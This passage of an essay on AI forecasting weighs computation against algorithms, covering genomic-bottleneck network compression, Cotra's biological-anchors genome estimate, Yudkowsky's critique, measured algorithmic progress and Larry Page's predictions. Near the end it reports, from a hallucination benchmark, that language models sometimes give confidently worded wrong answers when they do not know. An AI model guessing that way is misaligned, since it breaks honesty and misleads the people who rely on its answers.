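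Zador also suggested that the bottleneck might be useful, because it forces evolution to keep general rules and drop accidental detail. As evidence that the limit is not just physical, he noted that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours. This is not very persuasive, because most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeats, and selection can preserve only a limited amount of useful sequence against mutation.

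### Squeezing artificial networks

Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested the idea in a 2024 paper. They used a large network to do a task and a much smaller "genomic" network to generate its weights. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, which stands for the molecular tags on a cell. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. For the handwritten digits, they trained the large network briefly, trained the genomic network to imitate the resulting weights, used it to generate a new large network, and repeated this 500 times. They then measured how well the large network performed "at birth", before any further training.

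A genomic network with 1,973 parameters generated the weights of a large network with 322 times as many. At birth, before any training, the large network read 94 percent of digits correctly, compared with 98 percent with full training and 10 percent by guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy at birth was still 79 percent. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy at birth fell to chance, so the genomic network had captured specific wiring, not just a suitable spread of values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, 92-fold compression gave 76 percent at birth, compared with 89 percent for the fully trained network.

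The compressed networks started at a higher level than networks that started at random, but learned no faster after that. Wiring from the digits task made learning on pictures of clothing slightly slower than starting from scratch. The authors suspected that digits and clothing were both too simple to make the network learn anything general about images. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers did work, and the compressed wiring was as useful as the full set of weights despite having 92 times fewer parameters.

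These results make it more believable that a small genome can wire a capable brain, at least for narrow tasks. But the highest compression ratio at which performance held up was around 3,500, on a video game, far short of the 100,000 to 1,000,000 for the human cortex. Finding the short descriptions also took a lot of computation, because the researchers had to keep training the large network to learn what the small one should contain. Real evolution cannot do that, since what an animal learns is not written back into its genes.

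In June 2026, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues extended the method to recurrent networks in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Recurrent networks feed their activity back into themselves, which gives them a kind of memory. The researchers built networks from copies of one module of 20 to 80 neurons, adding a copy each time the task got harder. In the more demanding task, the network had to track whether the last *N* digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Linking two 80-neuron modules takes 6,400 weights, so training the links directly requires more parameters with every added module. When a small genomic network generated the links, the number of parameters stayed nearly constant as the task got harder.

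Both methods produced networks that handled sequences up to *N* = 40. The generated networks withstood random changes to their weights better when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. However, training was sensitive to the genomic network's random starting values, and some runs took much longer than others to start learning.

The result bears on Novella's doubt about repeated modules. With direct training, the links from one module to the next were almost unrelated (average correlations of 0.05 to 0.14), so an observer might have concluded that each had its own intricate design. The generated links were close to copies of one another (0.67 to 0.90) and did the same job, so much of the apparent complexity in the directly trained links was unnecessary. The same could be true of some of the brain's wiring, although a task that repeats one operation at every step is about the most favourable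 case for copying.

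## Computation or clever algorithms: forecasts and results, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the size of the human genome as an input to a formal AI forecast. She wanted to estimate when a company could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Like Page, she assumed in her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, that computation is the main obstacle. Page had said only that AI would take a lot of computation, and Cotra tried to work out how much.

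Cotra measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. She made six estimates of how many FLOP transformative AI would take, each based on a fact about biology. One used the number of bytes in human DNA.

### The genome as a number of parameters

The genome anchor works like this:

1. **Processing power.** Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that an artificial one would be ten times less efficient. That gives 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model handles as much information as a person does in a second.
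2. **Parameters.** The model has one adjustable number for each byte of the genome, or about 750 million.
3. **Examples.** The number of training examples rises with the number of parameters, at a rate estimated from existing neural networks.
4. **Length of each example.** Evolution could judge a genome only by how an animal's life turned out, so each example lasts between 1 and 32 subjective years, or about 5 on average.
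5. **Total.** Multiplying the processing power by the number and length of the examples gives the training computation.

With just one example per parameter, the total is 10^16 × 1.7 × 10^8 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 examples, or about 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra used ranges instead of single values, and her report gives a median of about 3 × 10^33, though a summary by the research group Epoch AI gives 10^33. The difference hardly matters, because Cotra allowed for the right number of parameters being a thousand times larger or smaller.

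Page had compared the genome with the code of an operating system and concluded that the brain's algorithms are probably simple. Cotra's calculation treats the bytes as numbers that training has to set, rather than as code. Setting them takes so much computation that a genome of under a gigabyte leads to a training run ten billion times larger than GPT-3's.

The reasoning behind the anchor resembles Zador's genomic bottleneck. Evolution searched among small genomes that could build large brains, which is much easier than searching among all possible large brains. Engineers might be able to do the same, though Cotra doubted they could do it soon. A model with so few parameters would perform about 13 million operations per parameter every subjective second, while she expected an ordinary network to perform at most about a thousand. Building one would be "a substantial step toward ordinary programming",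 because researchers would have to know far more about how brains work. On Cotra's account, then, building such a compact model would take more cleverness, whereas Page took the short genome as a sign that AI would need less.

She also tested the idea by considering mice, whose genome is about as long as ours. If the genome anchor were right, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost two or three million dollars in 2020, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network. Nobody had done this despite various attempts, which she considered substantial evidence against the anchor. She found the anchor more plausible as a guide to how many years-long training examples an ordinary network would need, and gave it a weight of 10 percent.

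| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of DNA, examples of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of hours to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
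| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. Cotra combined the six estimates with forecasts of computer prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and chose 2050 as her median date. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's version for general readers, gives a chance of over 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2055. The genome estimate has little influence on these dates because it lies near the middle of the other five.

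Cotra counted every byte of the genome but noted that a more careful version would account for how much of it concerns the brain. Using only the 64 to 83 MB that natural selection preserves would reduce the estimate by a factor of six or seven, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the future of AI since the 1990s, thought that no calculation of this kind could work. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for that comparison to mean anything. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know less about computation than about energy.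 He thought the amount of computation AI needs depends on how much its builders know, which can't be learned from biology.

His main historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected AI around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, the year after Page's lecture, but AI did not follow. This counts against Page too, at least if he meant that the methods of 2007 needed only bigger machines.

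Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's estimate was meant as a soft upper limit. He argued that by the time a company can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky had anticipated this and objected that the brute-force route might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

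Karnofsky's reply seems right for most of the anchors, and language models kept improving well past GPT-3, though companies also made many changes to how they train them. The reply is weaker for the genome anchor, because money alone would not produce a 750-million-parameter model that works like a genome. Somebody would first have to design it. An upper limit also gives little information about how much sooner AI might come, which was the part of the forecast that went wrong.

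### Why 2050 now looks late

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and thought she had been right about nearly everything except one number. By then, most estimates for AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 in 2022.

That number was the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed to reach the same result. Multiplying it by the growth in computation gives the growth in "effective" computation. Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate compounds to about 600-fold and the second to about 140,000-fold.

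The 10.7 is the product of 3.6 from computation and 3.0 from algorithms, with a small difference due to rounding. The 3.6 from computation alone happens to equal the growth that the forecasters expected from both sources together.

Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to improve by about 1.3-fold a year, which leaves about 2.8-fold a year for computation. The actual yearly growth factor was about 1.3 times what they expected for computation and about 2.3 times what they expected for algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error but 46 percent of the growth itself. Alexander's review therefore shows that forecasters underrated algorithms, but not that algorithms mattered more than computation.

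Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while frontier methods had much more room to improve.

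With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in about 2030. That is impressive for a framework from 2020, although it is easier to choose the right inputs in hindsight. The result does not quite refute Cotra's date, because she was forecasting AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. That is a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI, and such AI could still arrive well after AGI.

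### The clip as a correct prediction

In 2026, people sharing the clip of Page's AAAS remarks presented it as a prediction that had come true. The growth in training compute is good evidence for their view. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that it grew four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, a total increase of between one million and ten million times. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26.

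Page also seems to have been right that the core program would be short. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published microgpt, a program of about 200 lines of Python that trains a small language model and generates text with it. It uses no outside libraries. Karpathy described it as the complete algorithm and said that "everything else is just efficiency". At 40 characters a line, it would be about 8 kilobytes, or one 75,000th of Page's 600 MB. The decoder problem applies here too, because the Python interpreter that runs the program is thousands of times larger, but very little of the interpreter has anything to do with intelligence.

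The weights, which hold what a model has learned, are much larger. Kimi K2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes, about 1,700 times Page's figure for the genome. A short learning program can therefore produce something far larger than itself, given enough data and computation. Mahoney suggested this on the Hutter Prize list in 2007, and this version of Page's argument has held up best.

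However, nobody could have written those 200 lines in 2007. They implement the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and they leave out all the designs that failed along the way. Karpathy's remark about efficiency is also a bigger concession than it seems, because most of the recent cleverness has gone into efficiency. A version that needs a million times as much computation is the same algorithm on paper, but no company could afford to use it.

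### How much came from algorithms

The threefold yearly gain from algorithms in Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review compounds to 243-fold over five years. Without it, a company would have needed 243 times as much computation at the end of the five years to train an equally good model. This is hard to reconcile with Page's view that computation would matter far more than clever algorithms.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, twice the figure in Alexander's review. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, the higher estimate raises algorithms' share of progress from 46 percent to about 58 percent. These estimates differ too much to say with much confidence whether computation or algorithms contributed more since 2020.

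The contributions of computation and algorithms are also hard to separate. Earlier work had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To test this accounting, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much worse training became, as reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature for less than another tenfold, making the combined gain less than 100-fold.

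Much of the rest came from scale. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computation. By extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The transformer is only modestly better in a small training run, so a researcher without much computation might reasonably have ignored it.

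This helps Page's argument a good deal. If the most valuable algorithm of the period was valuable mainly because it made good use of huge computers, "computation or clever algorithms" is partly a false choice. Researchers also need computation to run the experiments that help them find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warns that if companies struggle to get enough computation, algorithmic improvements may become harder to find. The FLOP count of a final training run leaves out the experiments that made the run efficient.

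Still, AI has taken more work on algorithms than Page expected. He deserves credit for emphasising computation in 2007, and it was necessary, but modern computers running the methods of 2007 would not have produced a modern language model.

The genome anchor's median is 30 million times the 10^26 FLOP that only two public models had passed by April 2025, but Cotra's figure assumed the algorithms of 2020. Five years of progress at between three- and sixfold a year would make 10^26 FLOP worth between 2.4 × 10^28 and 7.8 × 10^29 in 2020 terms, still almost 4,000 times below the median at best. Most of the remaining gap comes from the assumption that each training example lasts about five years. If an hour were enough, the anchor would fall about 47,000-fold to 6 × 10^28, which is within that range. This doesn't vindicate the anchor, because anyone can make a number fit almost any outcome if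 one debatable assumption moves it 47,000-fold, which was roughly Yudkowsky's complaint.

### Was it "not that far off"?

Page gave no date, so his remark about timing can be judged only loosely. The weaker version, that AI was nearer than people thought, can be compared with expectations at the time. In an informal poll at a July 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 percent of respondents said it would take more than 50 years for machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would never happen.

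The forecasts that Alexander reviewed in 2026 give much shorter timelines, and the corrected version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. If that date is right, Page spoke 23 years before it, and most of the people polled in 2006 were wrong by decades.

These are still forecasts, and 2030 is towards the early end of the range. Forecasters also change their minds quickly; Cotra moved her own date ten years earlier within two years. But Page's weaker claim would hold even if AGI arrived in the early 2040s, since that would still be sooner than most of those polled expected. His stronger claim, that AI was "not that far off" in 2007, is harder to judge because two decades is a short time in the history of science but a long one for a company planning its products.

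AI has not met Page's standard of a perfect answer to any query. A different clip, from his interview in 2000, had already spread widely in late 2025. In *The AI Prophecies*, Bordoloi (2025) thought Page was right about the direction, since Google's search page now shows written answers instead of only listing links, but that Page had not foreseen that some answers would be wrong yet confidently worded.

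The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, out of all the questions it failed to answer correctly.

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly, not out of all questions. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly. At a rate of 50 percent, it gives wrong answers to 20 of the other 40 and declines 20. At 4 percent, it gives one or two wrong answers and declines about 38. The second model is much more trustworthy, but it still leaves 40 questions without a correct answer. The test is somewhat harsh on Page's idea, because he wanted a machine that could look things up on the web. But a model that guesses when it should look something up would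 still fall short of his standard.
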